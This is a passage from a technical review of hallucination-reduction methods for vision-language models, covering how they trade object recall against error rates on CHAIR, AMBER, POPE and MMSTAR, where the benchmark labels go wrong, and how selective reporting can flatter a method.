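The usual way to compare error rate and recall is a scatter plot, with error rate on the horizontal axis and recall on the vertical. A method above and to the left of the unmodified model names more real objects with a lower error rate. One above and to the right names more real objects but has a higher error rate. One below and to the left has a lower error rate but names fewer real objects. This last result is the hardest to interpret, because a method can produce it by dropping mostly wrong objects or by dropping objects indiscriminately.

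### What random deletion would achieve

A null model separates the two. Suppose every caption names eight different objects, each wrong with probability 0.1, and every image contains nine objects on the reference list. On average 7.2 of the eight are right, so recall is 80 per cent. The null model then deletes objects from the captions at random.

| Objects kept | CHAIR_S | CHAIR_I | Object recall |
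|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 57% | 10% | 80% |
| 6 | 47% | 10% | 60% |
| 4 | 34% | 10% | 40% |
| 2 | 19% | 10% | 20% |

Deleting half of all mentions cuts CHAIR_S from 57 to 34 per cent, which would look like a strong result in a paper that reported nothing else. Recall halves, and CHAIR_I stays where it was. More generally, if deletion keeps a share k of the objects and CHAIR_S starts at S, then

CHAIR_S after deletion = 1 − (1 − S)ᵏ

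Since recall shrinks by the same factor k, the formula gives the CHAIR_S that random deletion would reach at any level of recall. A method shows better grounding only if its CHAIR_S is lower than random deletion's at the same recall. Random deletion leaves CHAIR_I unchanged, so checking whether a method lowers CHAIR_I is often enough to tell the two apart.

A method must beat random deletion to show that it uses the image better, but that is not enough. Objects mentioned later in a caption tend to be hallucinated more often, so stopping the caption early also beats random deletion, without using the image any better.

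### Six methods on three models

Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test of this trade-off in *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?*, applying six methods to the 7-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.5, its successor LLaVA-NeXT, and InstructBLIP. VCD and M3ID are contrastive. AGLA combines the scores for the full image with those for a masked copy that keeps the relevant regions. CAAC evens out attention across the image tokens and raises it when the model is unsure of the next word. CEI takes the hidden state from which the model predicts its first word and mixes it into later steps. AFTER steers the hidden states towards those the model has when it reads a factual description instead of seeing the image.

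The CHAIR scores come from detailed descriptions of 500 MSCOCO images, each limited to 512 tokens. Each cell gives CHAIR_S, CHAIR_I and object recall, in per cent.

| Method | LLaVA-NeXT | LLaVA-1.5 | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, no method | 33.0 / 9.1 / 64.7 | 46.6 / 14.8 / 79.6 | 50.8 / 15.9 / 75.7 |
| VCD | 42.6 / 10.7 / 69.9 | 53.8 / 16.0 / 80.0 | 59.2 / 17.1 / 74.8 |
| M3ID | 40.8 / 12.3 / 65.2 | 56.2 / 15.7 / 82.2 | 69.8 / 21.3 / 74.0 |
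| AGLA | 29.6 / 8.2 / 59.4 | 55.2 / 14.7 / 78.2 | 51.0 / 13.5 / 72.4 |
| CAAC | 30.0 / 8.7 / 64.8 | 38.2 / 12.1 / 74.4 | 38.6 / 11.6 / 72.8 |
| CEI | 30.6 / 9.8 / 64.5 | 31.0 / 9.5 / 68.6 | 30.4 / 8.0 / 69.2 |
| AFTER | 25.8 / 9.3 / 62.9 | 39.6 / 10.5 / 76.5 | 30.6 / 7.6 / 69.4 |

They repeated the comparison on AMBER's 1,004 images. Here each cell gives Hal, the share of responses with a hallucination, and Cover (object recall).

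| Method | LLaVA-NeXT | LLaVA-1.5 | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, no method | 50.3 / 61.1 | 31.3 / 48.7 | 38.2 / 54.1 |
| VCD | 59.2 / 63.6 | 44.0 / 51.0 | 43.1 / 54.3 |
| M3ID | 61.3 / 60.4 | 43.5 / 56.9 | 46.2 / 51.1 |
| AGLA | 50.3 / 59.9 | 36.7 / 51.0 | 35.1 / 54.0 |
| CAAC | 48.2 / 60.5 | 23.0 / 48.3 | 34.4 / 51.6 |
| CEI | 51.1 / 60.7 | 25.7 / 47.3 | 29.4 / 51.8 |
| AFTER | 35.6 / 58.7 | 30.3 / 51.4 | 27.6 / 51.9 |

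Fazli and colleagues use the term "risk suppression" when a method makes fewer unsupported claims because it makes fewer claims about the image overall, without improving its grounding. On LLaVA-NeXT, the model discussed in their main text, AGLA and AFTER reduced CHAIR_S but lost 5.3 and 1.8 points of recall, respectively, while CAAC and CEI kept recall almost unchanged. They say the term describes a pattern in the scores and does not explain why each method behaves as it does.

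VCD and M3ID did the opposite on the two LLaVA models, raising both hallucination and recall. The paper attributes this to the methods favouring tokens that depend on the image, which makes the model over-descriptive. Longer captions cannot fully explain the change, because VCD gained 5.2 points of recall on LLaVA-NeXT with slightly shorter captions. The baseline used greedy decoding, but the paper does not state whether VCD and M3ID used sampling, as VCD's released code does. If they did, sampling could account for part of the extra hallucination. On InstructBLIP, both methods lowered recall and increased hallucination, so a trade-off between hallucination and recall does not explain their results there.

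### How far the correlations carry the argument

The paper supports its claim with two correlations, 0.73 between CHAIR_S and recall and 0.70 between Hal and Cover. Both use only LLaVA-NeXT results, with seven data points each (six methods and the unmodified model). Neither is significant at the usual 5 per cent level, with p-values of about 0.06 and 0.08. Each correlation also falls to 0.47 when one method is removed, VCD for the first and AFTER for the second.

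The appendix tables give better evidence than the main text that errors and recall are linked. On CHAIR, the correlation is 0.90 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.79 for InstructBLIP, and both are significant. On AMBER, it is 0.77 for LLaVA-1.5 but only 0.20 for InstructBLIP. Together, the six correlations make a link likely, though its strength varies a good deal.

The paper also asserts that no method reached the upper-left quadrant, but its own tables contain two exceptions. CAAC on LLaVA-NeXT lowered CHAIR_S by 3.0 points, or 15 fewer captions with an error, and left recall effectively unchanged (up 0.1 points). AFTER on LLaVA-1.5 lowered Hal by 1.0 point and raised Cover by 2.7, which the paper acknowledges in its appendix. However, Fazli and colleagues trained part of AFTER on AMBER, which may have helped its results on that benchmark.

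Two of the study's four authors, Mehrdad Fazli and Ziwei Zhu, also developed CAAC and CEI, the two methods that the main text singles out for preserving recall. The two methods preserved recall only on LLaVA-NeXT. On LLaVA-1.5, CAAC lost 5.2 points of recall and CEI lost 11.0, more than any other method in the CHAIR table. The appendix acknowledges these losses and attributes the methods' low error rates on that model "entirely" to risk suppression.

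The settings also favoured some methods over others. CEI's values were tuned for each of the three models. The study kept a method's default settings on models its developers had not tested, which affects at least VCD, CAAC and AFTER on LLaVA-NeXT. AGLA's code samples at temperature 1 by default, which Fazli and colleagues mention as an exception to their otherwise greedy set-up. If that default applied here, AGLA was at a disadvantage against the baseline.

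### Most of the cautious methods beat random deletion

A comparison with random deletion shows that CEI does not reduce hallucination entirely by leaving out objects. CEI cut LLaVA-1.5's recall from 79.6 to 68.6 per cent, so the model mentioned 86 per cent as many real objects as before. Deleting objects at random until recall fell to that level would have lowered CHAIR_S from 46.6 to about 42, whereas CEI lowered it to 31.0.

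The same data can be used to estimate how many correct mentions a method loses for each wrong one it avoids. For every 100 correct mentions, unmodified LLaVA-1.5 makes 17.4 wrong ones (14.8 / 85.2). If correct mentions change in proportion to recall, CEI leaves 86.2 correct and 9.0 wrong. It therefore loses 13.8 correct mentions and avoids 8.3 wrong ones, a ratio of 1.7 to 1. The table shows both calculations for the three methods that clearly reduced CHAIR_S on the two older models.

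| Model and method | CHAIR_S, measured | CHAIR_S, random deletion at the same recall | Correct mentions lost per wrong one avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, CAAC | 38.2 | 44 | 1.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5, CEI | 31.0 | 42 | 1.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5, AFTER | 39.6 | 45 | 0.6 |
| InstructBLIP, CAAC | 38.6 | 49 | 0.6 |
| InstructBLIP, CEI | 30.4 | 48 | 0.8 |
| InstructBLIP, AFTER | 30.6 | 48 | 0.7 |

Deleting object mentions at random removes between 5 and 6 correct mentions for each wrong one. All six results are far better than that, so these methods disproportionately remove wrong mentions.

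Ending captions early is a harder standard to beat. In Sandhu and colleagues' test of token caps, about 28 per cent of the object mentions that LLaVA-1.5 added after the first 64 tokens were wrong. Cutting that text would remove about 2.6 correct mentions for each wrong one, but fewer real objects would be lost if some of those mentions were repeats. CAAC and CEI have ratios of 1.5 and 1.7 on the same model, so they are not clearly better than ending captions early. AFTER probably is better, since its captions were longer than the baseline's.

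The results for LLaVA-NeXT are less encouraging. AGLA's CHAIR_S of 29.6 is close to the 31 that random deletion would give. CEI and AFTER lowered CHAIR_S but slightly raised CHAIR_I, which can happen if the same share of errors is concentrated in fewer captions.

### Why more attention to the image can narrow a caption

In an earlier study, *Visual Attention Never Fades*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that a method that boosts attention to the image lost recall. They tested several methods on LLaVA-1.5, using five random samples of 500 MSCOCO images, and compared them with SPARC, their own training-free method.

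| Method | CHAIR_S | CHAIR_I | Object recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No method | 53.96 | 15.30 | 79.46 |
| OPERA | 55.68 | 15.46 | 78.82 |
| VCD | 57.92 | 16.78 | 77.50 |
| Volcano | 46.16 | 12.46 | 77.82 |
| PAI | 34.92 | 9.36 | 72.44 |
| SPARC | 51.52 | 12.28 | 79.98 |

Jung and colleagues conclude that existing methods raise precision (the share of mentions that are right, or 1 − CHAIR_I) but lower recall. This is true of PAI and of Volcano, which has a model revise its first answer, but OPERA and VCD did worse on both measures. Fazli and colleagues later found that VCD slightly raised recall on the same model, which conflicts with the loss that Jung and colleagues report.

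PAI reduced hallucination the most, but it also lowered recall the most. Deleting object mentions at random until recall fell to PAI's level would give a CHAIR_S of about 51, so PAI too is much more selective than random deletion. By the calculation used above, it loses about one correct mention for each wrong one it avoids.

Jung and colleagues trace the lost recall to how PAI boosts attention. PAI raises each image token's attention score in proportion to the score itself, so tokens that already receive much attention gain the most. Late in a caption, many of these are "sinks", image tokens that attract attention whatever the model is describing. The researchers recorded where LLaVA-1.5 attended during the first 100 tokens of 3,000 captions and measured the distance between every pair of attention patterns. With the boost, the pattern hardly changed through the caption. In a separate test,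 a language model rated the sentences within a caption as more alike when the boost was used. Attending to the same parts of the image could plausibly lower recall by making the model describe the same things repeatedly, but the experiment did not track individual lost objects.

SPARC instead picks out image tokens whose attention has just risen. With a for a token's current attention and ā for its running average over earlier steps, SPARC selects the token if

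(a − ā) / ā > τ

For LLaVA-1.5 the threshold τ is 1.5, so a token with an average of 0.002 must exceed 0.005. Each selection multiplies the token's influence on all later steps by 1.1, so five selections raise it by 61 per cent. The boost therefore grows with the length of the caption and depends on what the model has been describing.

SPARC lowered CHAIR_I by 3 points and raised recall by 0.5 points. The recall gain may be noise, but PAI did not manage to lower CHAIR_I that much without losing recall. CHAIR_S fell by only 2.4 points. Jung and colleagues attribute this to SPARC starting late, so it does little to prevent early errors, and a single error is enough for a caption to count as hallucinated. In a comparison of 100 captions, human judges also preferred SPARC to the unmodified model on precision and recall.

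SPARC's results depend on tuning. Jung and colleagues chose a different τ for each model. On a separate score for overall caption quality, LLaVA-1.5 got 56.4 unmodified, 61.5 with τ at 1.5 and 52.0 with τ at 0.5. Raising the multiplier from 1.1 to 1.12 brought precision close to PAI's but pushed recall slightly below the baseline. SPARC therefore also trades recall for precision, but it achieves a better combination of the two than PAI.

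*Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* concludes from this study that verbosity can be used to game both precision and recall. That is a reason to report the two together, because changing verbosity alone tends to improve one and worsen the other.

### When a paper reports that recall held steady

Several developers report both hallucination and recall, and find little or no loss of recall. For example, Fazli, Wei and Zhu (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models via Adaptive Attention Calibration*, reported that CAAC cut LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR_S from 55.2 to 39.2 with recall unchanged. The later study by Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues found that recall fell by 5.2 points. CAAC itself performed almost identically in the two papers, so the discrepancy comes from their different baseline results.

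| Recall on CHAIR | Baseline, 2025 | CAAC, 2025 | Baseline, 2026 | CAAC, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 73.8 | 73.9 | 79.6 | 74.4 |
| InstructBLIP | 71.1 | 72.6 | 75.7 | 72.8 |

The 2026 baseline used greedy decoding. The 2025 baseline probably used direct sampling, because the same paper lists 83.8 per cent POPE accuracy for unmodified LLaVA-1.5 in the random setting. That is close to Yin and colleagues' score for direct sampling and well below their score for greedy decoding. A weak baseline can evidently hide a loss of recall as well as inflate a gain in accuracy.

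Even against that baseline, CAAC lowered Cover on AMBER from 50.4 to 47.6 for LLaVA-1.5 and from 52.7 to 47.8 for InstructBLIP, with captions of up to 512 tokens.

Fazli, Wei and Zhu (2026) gave no object recall with their main CHAIR scores for CEI in *Context-Aware Decoding for Faithful Vision-Language Generation*. They relied on AMBER and described its Cover score as comparable, although it fell from 50.4 to 48.1 on LLaVA-1.5. The later study found a much larger loss on CHAIR for the same model, where recall fell by 11.0 points.

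*AFTER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) has the best reported record. It lowered Hal by 10 to 16 points on three models, while Cover never changed by more than 0.3. The method trains a small network on annotated MSCOCO images, so it is not strictly training-free. Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues only partly reproduced the result in their re-test. On InstructBLIP, Hal fell by 10.6 points, but Cover also fell by 2.2. On LLaVA-1.5, where the two papers' baselines nearly agree, Hal fell by 1.0 point, compared with 11.1 in the original paper. They trained the network on AMBER, which may explain some of the difference.

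*Focus Matters* (2026) tried to measure whether an intervention suppresses hallucinated object words more than correct ones. It fed the original model's captions back unchanged and recorded how the intervention changed the probability of each object word. The default intervention lowered the log-probability of hallucinated words by 0.156 on average, a fall of about 14 per cent in probability, and had a much smaller effect on correct object words.

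Comparing changes in log-probability can make an unselective method look selective. Suppose an intervention lowers the logit of every object word by 0.5, whether the word is right or wrong. A word at 95 per cent drops to 92, a change of 0.03 in log-probability. A word at 30 per cent drops to 21, a change of 0.37. Hallucinated words tend to have lower probabilities, as the 2025 CAAC paper by Fazli and colleagues shows for InstructBLIP, so a uniform penalty would lower their log-probabilities more. Comparing changes in log-odds instead would remove the problem.

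### Do the gains carry over to other tasks?

If a method helps a model use the image better, the model might also answer other visual questions better. Fazli and colleagues tested this with MMSTAR, a set of 1,500 multiple-choice questions chosen so that they can't be answered from the text alone. It has six categories of 250 questions, from coarse perception to mathematics. The table gives overall accuracy without any method, then the change in percentage points with each method.

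| Method | LLaVA-NeXT | LLaVA-1.5 | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, no method | 33.6 | 32.8 | 32.0 |
| VCD | +1.6 | −0.1 | −3.5 |
| M3ID | −0.1 | +0.5 | −1.2 |
| AGLA | −0.7 | −1.5 | +1.8 |
| CAAC | −0.1 | −0.3 | −2.1 |
| CEI | +0.1 | −1.4 | −3.7 |
| AFTER | −0.5 | −0.4 | +1.1 |

Accuracy rose in five cases and fell in thirteen, with an average loss of 0.6 points. No method improved more than one model. If two runs were independent, the difference in accuracy between them would have a standard error of about 1.7 points, so only the losses of VCD and CEI on InstructBLIP stand out. This is fair evidence that the methods don't generally improve accuracy, but only weak evidence that they generally reduce it.

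Fine-grained perception suffered most consistently, falling in 14 of 18 cases and by 1.5 points on average over all 18. The larger swings in single categories deserve less weight. AGLA raised LLaVA-1.5's mathematics score from 19.6 to 26.0 per cent, but each question has four options, so guessing would score 25 per cent. It lowered the science and technology score by 10.4 points, to 14.8 per cent, which is so far below chance that it suggests a problem with the form of the answers rather than a loss of knowledge.

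The MMSTAR results do not support Fazli and colleagues' expectation that cautious methods would do worst. They expected this because the benchmark forces a model to commit to an answer. VCD, which made captions no more cautious, had one of the two largest losses on InstructBLIP. AFTER gained on MMSTAR, even though it lowered InstructBLIP's recall on CHAIR by 6.3 points. MMSTAR is a useful check for side effects, but its scores are weak evidence of whether captions leave things out.

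### When caution is worth its price

The 2025 CAAC paper treats recall as "less relevant" than the hallucination rate and argues that factual correctness should come first in safety-critical work such as healthcare. Some users would agree that omissions matter less. Someone tagging photographs for an archive may prefer a missing tag to a false one, and a person who can see the image will notice an omission and can ask about it.

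But omissions can be dangerous too. A blind pedestrian who relies on a description needs to hear about an approaching bicycle, and can't tell if the model has left it out. Jung and colleagues name assistance for visually impaired people as a use that needs both precision and recall. Knowing that a use is safety-critical is therefore not enough to decide which error is worse.

Based on the CHAIR results above, AFTER is worth using on LLaVA-1.5 if a hallucinated object does at least 0.6 times as much harm as a missing one. For CEI on the same model, the threshold is 1.7 times. These thresholds count all objects equally, so they would mislead a user who cares mainly about a few kinds of object, such as vehicles.

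Users can also make a model more cautious by asking it to be. When Nguyen and colleagues added warnings to their prompts, InstructBLIP lost about one correct mention for each wrong one it avoided, which is roughly PAI's rate on LLaVA-1.5. The warnings required no change to the decoding.

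## Why can a method gain on POPE and lose on CHAIR?

With greedy decoding, VCD raises LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy by 1.5 points in POPE's random setting on MSCOCO. Yin and colleagues also used greedy decoding when they tested VCD and SID on four other benchmarks, and both methods did worse than greedy decoding alone on every measure.

| Test | Greedy, no contrast | VCD | SID |
|---|---|---|---|
| MME perception | 1475.1 | 1389.9 | 1396.4 |
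| MME cognition | 349.6 | 294.6 | 304.1 |
| CHAIR_S (lower is better) | 21.6 | 25.4 | 24.9 |
| CHAIR_I (lower is better) | 7.2 | 8.1 | 7.5 |
| NoCaps | 83.8 | 81.2 | 81.9 |
| LLaVA-Bench | 65.7 | 64.6 | 64.9 |

The LLaVA-Bench losses are about one point on 60 questions and prove little. The CHAIR_S result for VCD is stronger evidence because Fazli and colleagues also found more hallucination with VCD, on three models. There are also losses on MME, another yes/no test, so the difference between answering questions and writing captions cannot explain all the losses. Yin and colleagues attribute the MME losses to the model having no initial lean towards "No" there, so a push towards "Yes" would have no bias to correct. This is plausible, but they don't report yes-rates for MME.

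Li, Zhou and colleagues found a similar split in *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination* (2025). On LLaVA-1.5-7B, VCD raised F1 on yes/no questions from 77.6 to 81.3. But on Object HalBench, which counts hallucinated objects in captions as CHAIR does, the share of captions with an error rose from 46.7 to 47.4 per cent. The yes/no baseline is low for greedy decoding, so part of the F1 gain may again come from random sampling.

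### Confirming an object and choosing to mention it

A POPE question names the object, and the model only has to confirm or deny that it is there, usually with its first token. When writing a caption, the model makes a hundred or more choices and decides for itself which objects to mention. It can avoid a hallucinated word only by choosing another word or ending the text, because a caption has no equivalent of answering "No".

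The scores also differ because POPE gives credit for recognising present objects, while CHAIR counts only errors. A method that makes a model more likely to say an object is present can therefore improve its POPE score and worsen its CHAIR score. Suppose an image shows ten objects, and ten other plausible objects are absent. The table assumes that the model's caption mentions exactly the objects it would confirm if asked, and that its errors are independent.

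| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Present objects affirmed | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Absent objects affirmed, on average | 0.5 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Accuracy on yes/no questions | 82.5% | 85.0% |
| CHAIR_I | 6.7% | 11.1% |
| CHAIR_S | 40% | 65% |

POPE accuracy rises because the model correctly identifies two more objects for every extra one it hallucinates. The correct objects don't affect CHAIR_S, and they only add to the denominator of CHAIR_I, which is too little to offset the extra hallucinations.

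VCD raises both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate on POPE, which fits this example. Fazli and colleagues found that hallucination and recall both rose in the LLaVA models' captions, which also fits. But recall fell in Jung and colleagues' test, so a greater tendency to affirm objects is not the whole explanation.

### A method that needs long answers

OPERA has the opposite problem, because POPE can hardly detect its effect. *OPERA* (Huang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) compared the method with beam search on four models. It limited captions to 512 tokens and averaged the POPE scores over the three settings.

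| Model | CHAIR_S, beam search | CHAIR_S, OPERA | POPE F1, beam search | POPE F1, OPERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 55.6 | 46.4 | 84.4 | 84.8 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 30.6 | 26.2 | 70.3 | 73.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 48.8 | 44.6 | 84.9 | 85.4 |
| Shikra | 50.4 | 36.2 | 82.5 | 82.7 |

On Shikra, OPERA cuts CHAIR_S by 14.2 points and improves POPE by 0.2. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that OPERA's gains are marginal for answers shorter than ten tokens.

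OPERA has little to act on in a short answer because its penalty depends only on attention to the model's own earlier text. When the model picks "Yes" or "No" as its first token, it has written nothing yet, so there is nothing to penalise. OPERA also goes back to an earlier token only after at least 15 recent tokens have pointed to it, and a reply such as "Yes, there is a chair in the image." is too short for that. SPARC's boost is gradual, so it too has little time to act in a short answer.

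OPERA's measured gain also depends on whether it is compared with greedy decoding or beam search. With greedy decoding, LLaVA-1.5 scored 45.0 on CHAIR_S, almost the same as OPERA's 44.6. With a limit of 64 tokens, OPERA had a clearer advantage, scoring 14.2 compared with 20.6 for greedy decoding and 18.8 for beam search. On POPE, switching LLaVA-1.5 from greedy decoding to beam search raised F1 from 82.2 to 84.9, over five times as much as OPERA then added. Beam search probably helped because it compares whole replies rather than first tokens.

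### Better captions and worse POPE scores

Some trained methods greatly improve captions but lose points on POPE. One is APASI, from *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Self-Injecting Hallucinations* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The model first describes an image. Then, without access to the image, it replaces some of the sentences with ones about objects that often accompany those in the description. Training teaches the model to prefer the original description. Both versions have the same number of sentences, so the training does not directly reward brevity, but the main results include neither caption length nor object recall.

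| Model | CHAIR_S | POPE F1 | POPE F1, description first |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 51.0 | 85.9 | 86.9 |
| With APASI | 38.1 | 85.6 | 87.0 |
| With APASI, more training data | 23.2 | 85.0 | 87.4 |

Lu and colleagues explain that APASI trains the model to write descriptions, not to answer questions. They tested this by asking the model to describe the image before answering, and the last column shows the results. The version with more data went from 0.9 points behind the original model to 0.5 ahead. The change is small, but it suggests that training improved a skill the model doesn't use when it answers immediately.

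The results on the two tests conflict even more for RLAIF-V, another trained method in their comparison. It has the best CHAIR_S of all the methods listed (20.8) but the worst POPE F1 (78.9). Training against unsupported claims may have made the model too ready to answer "No", but Lu and colleagues don't report the yes-rates that could confirm this.

Even two yes/no tests can give opposite results. The APASI version that lost 0.9 points on POPE raised F1 on AMBER's yes/no questions from 74.7 to 86.7. AMBER's questions also cover attributes and relations, so a POPE score doesn't show how a method will do on yes/no questions in general.

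### Errors in POPE's answers

POPE takes its correct answers from MSCOCO's annotations. Neuhaus and Hein (2025) checked these answers in *RePOPE* by having two people relabel all 500 images and agree on each answer. The "Yes" questions are the same in all three of POPE's settings.

| POPE's answer | Setting | Wrong | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | All | 9.3% | 13.8% |
| No | Random | 0.3% | 1.3% |
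| No | Popular | 2.6% | 4.4% |
| No | Adversarial | 2.2% | 7.3% |

In most of the errors, MSCOCO lists an object that the image does not show. Annotators labelled a scooter as a motorcycle, a keyboard and mouse as a laptop, and parsley as broccoli. Missing labels were rarer, and were typically for objects that are hard to see, such as people behind glass or chairs behind a tennis player. Ambiguous cases included a teddy bear labelled "bear".

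RePOPE corrects POPE's wrong answers and drops its ambiguous questions, leaving 2,774 questions in the random setting, 1,159 of them with the answer "Yes". On the original 3,000 questions, a person who made no mistakes would answer "Yes" between 38.6 and 46.2 per cent of the time, depending on how they answered the ambiguous ones. LLaVA-1.5-7B's yes-rate with greedy decoding is 39.2 per cent, which is within this range, so part of its apparent bias towards "No" may come from POPE's labels.

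The model may still miss many objects, because false "Yes" answers can offset the misses and leave the yes-rate correct. PaliGemma-3B, one of the 17 models that Neuhaus and Hein tested, offers a rough comparison, since its yes-rate in the random setting is 39.0 per cent, close to LLaVA-1.5's. It answered "No" to 340 questions labelled "Yes" in POPE, but it had only 141 misses under RePOPE's labels. At least 199 of those 340 answers, or 59 per cent, were therefore counted as misses because of a wrong or ambiguous label.

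Bad labels could account for all of VCD's gain in the random setting, which consists of about 130 more hits and 85 more false alarms. A wrong "Yes" label turns a hit into a false alarm, and an ambiguous label removes it from the count. If wrong and ambiguous labels occur in the same ratio as in POPE as a whole, the gain disappears once 25 to 41 per cent of the extra hits have bad labels, depending on how many of the extra false alarms do too. The extra hits come from questions labelled "Yes" that LLaVA-1.5 had answered "No". When PaliGemma-3B answered "No" to questions labelled "Yes", 59 per cent of the labels were bad. But that figure comes from a different model, and Neuhaus and Hein compared models rather than decoding methods. Running VCD on RePOPE would settle the question.

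The corrected labels changed the ranking of models considerably. The table shows some of the largest moves, with scores averaged over the three settings.

| Model | Yes-rate on POPE | POPE F1 (rank) | RePOPE F1 (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 54.0% | 90.1 (1) | 91.3 (10) |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 52.8% | 89.7 (4) | 91.1 (12) |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Llama | 52.2% | 89.3 (7) | 89.8 (16) |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 43.7% | 88.7 (12) | 94.1 (2) |
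| PaliGemma2-3B | 41.2% | 87.4 (14) | 92.9 (4) |

The three models that fell in rank answered "Yes" more often. Because some of POPE's "Yes" labels were wrong, these models had gained points for saying that absent objects were present, while more cautious models had lost points for correctly answering "No". Ranks exaggerate the differences somewhat, because the top 14 models on POPE were within 2.7 points of each other.

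Label errors can also make up most of a good system's apparent mistakes. *SpecLook* (2026), which proposes a faster way for vision-language agents to inspect images, examined 234 answers that POPE counted as wrong. RePOPE reversed the label for 137 of them and dropped 41 as ambiguous, leaving 56 clear mistakes. Correcting the labels can widen the gap between methods. In the adversarial setting, SpecLook's lead over a competitor grew from 1.3 points to 1.6 or 1.8, depending on the model it worked with.

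### What CHAIR misses and wrongly counts

CHAIR also relies on MSCOCO's annotations, so some of the same errors should affect it. If an image's annotations wrongly include a laptop, a caption that invents the laptop gets credit, and a caption that leaves it out loses object recall. Neuhaus and Hein did not measure this effect.

CHAIR also checks for only 80 object types and their synonyms. Rohrbach and colleagues developed the metric for single-sentence captions and found a hallucinated object in 7.4 to 17.7 per cent of them, depending on the system. Today's models write whole paragraphs, with many more details that CHAIR's vocabulary does not cover.

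CHAIR can miss many invented details. In an example from Huang and colleagues, InstructBLIP described a polar bear in the water with a carrot in its mouth, then added "several smaller carrots", leaves, sticks and small rocks. CHAIR counts the smaller carrots as the same type of object as the real one, and leaves, sticks and rocks are not on its list of objects. All these additions could be invented and the caption would still get a perfect score. CHAIR also does not measure errors in colour, position or the relations between objects.

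A method could therefore improve its CHAIR score by accident, by making a model write about lamps and curtains instead of chairs and books, even when the lamps and curtains are invented. The unjustified flags that Feng and colleagues found can also make a method that adds correct details look worse than it is.

### What broader tests repair

AMBER has its own annotations, so it avoids MSCOCO's labelling errors, but its caption scores still depend on a list of objects, which can also have gaps.

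POPEv2, from Li, Zhou and colleagues, removes the evidence for an object instead of asking about an unrelated one. They took 500 images from MSCOCO's training set and covered one object in each with a black patch. The model gets the same question about both versions, and the correct answer is "Yes" for the original and "No" for the altered image. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "Yes" to 95.4 per cent of the questions about original images and 51.0 per cent of those about altered ones. Its overall yes-rate of 73.2 per cent is far higher than on POPE, so a method that corrects a lean towards "No" has no such lean to correct here.

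VCD raised F1 on POPEv2 from 77.4 to 78.5. The published scores imply that its hit rate rose by 2.0 points to 97.4 per cent, while its false-alarm rate fell by only 0.2 points. The gain therefore came almost entirely from the original images, and VCD barely reduced the hallucinations that POPEv2 is meant to expose.

OPERA's result on POPEv2 is more surprising, since the answers are short. The model's accuracy on altered images rose from 49.0 to 58.6 per cent. Beam search may account for some of this gain, but the comparison has no beam-search baseline. OPERA's scores are also inconsistent, because its yes-rate and its accuracy on altered images imply an F1 of 81.3, not the 79.3 in the paper.

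The black patch introduces its own bias. A model may guess what a visible patch in the middle of a kitchen is hiding, and if it guesses correctly, its answer is marked wrong. POPEv2 therefore measures how strongly a model relies on context in unusual images, which may differ from how often it hallucinates in ordinary photographs.

Using a language model as the judge removes the limit on vocabulary. Huang and colleagues gave GPT-4 descriptions of regions in each image and had it check captions sentence by sentence, including colours, numbers and positions. GPT-4 could not see the images and was told to count any object missing from the descriptions as a hallucination. As with CHAIR, a caption could therefore be marked wrong for correctly mentioning something the annotators had left out. Open-vocabulary scores that compare captions with human references have the same weakness.

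Huang and colleagues also gave GPT-4V the image and asked it to rate pairs of captions for accuracy and detail. This doesn't depend on annotations, but GPT-4V is itself a vision-language model and can make the same kinds of mistake as the models it rates. They instructed it to ignore the order of the two captions. Presenting each pair in both orders would have been a better safeguard, since a model may not follow such an instruction.

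Judge scores can also vary between studies. On LLaVA-Bench, VCD lowered the score by 1.1 points in Yin and colleagues' greedy test and raised it by 1.2 in the test by Li, Zhou and colleagues. Lu and colleagues list a VCD score 2.4 points above their baseline. The benchmark has only 60 questions and the set-ups probably differed, so none of these results is good evidence for or against VCD.

### How a favourable choice of test misleads

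Yin and colleagues' greedy results for VCD include nine POPE comparisons on LLaVA-1.5-7B and the six other measures above. VCD improved two of these fifteen results, the random and popular POPE settings on MSCOCO. A paper reporting only those two would show a consistent gain, but VCD lost an average of 1.9 points on GQA and 2.6 on A-OKVQA.

A developer who tries enough tests can get a favourable result by chance. Suppose a method has no effect and its developer runs six independent tests. Each has a 16 per cent chance of showing an improvement of more than one standard error, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.84⁶, or 65 per cent. Reporting only the best result would then make a useless method look promising. Developers can do this without intending to mislead, because they may just use the tests that earlier papers used.

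Missing results also make it hard to compare methods. Lu and colleagues compare ten earlier methods, but only four have scores in every column. Three have no CHAIR score, and one of these has no score on any of the hallucination benchmarks. The POPE scores listed for VCD and OPERA match the ones their developers published, so the comparison probably combines results from different set-ups. RLAIF-V, one of the four methods with complete results, would have seemed the best on the list if only its CHAIR results had been available, and the worst if only its POPE results had been.

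## What did later re-tests find, and how far do they agree?

Most later measurements of VCD and OPERA come from papers that propose a rival method and run the older ones for comparison. The rival method's developers benefit if the older methods score badly, and they usually put more work into tuning their own. Yin and colleagues, Bendre and colleagues, and Fazli and colleagues instead set out to check a claim. Such a paper is more striking if the claim fails, and the test by Fazli and colleagues included two team members' own methods. Benchmark studies have to show that existing tests mislead in order to justify a new one. *CONCOR* is a benchmark study, and three of its four authors also developed YARD, a decoding method that they left out of the benchmark.

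None of these groups benefits if VCD works, so their agreement that it fails counts for less than agreement among neutral testers would.

### VCD on yes/no questions

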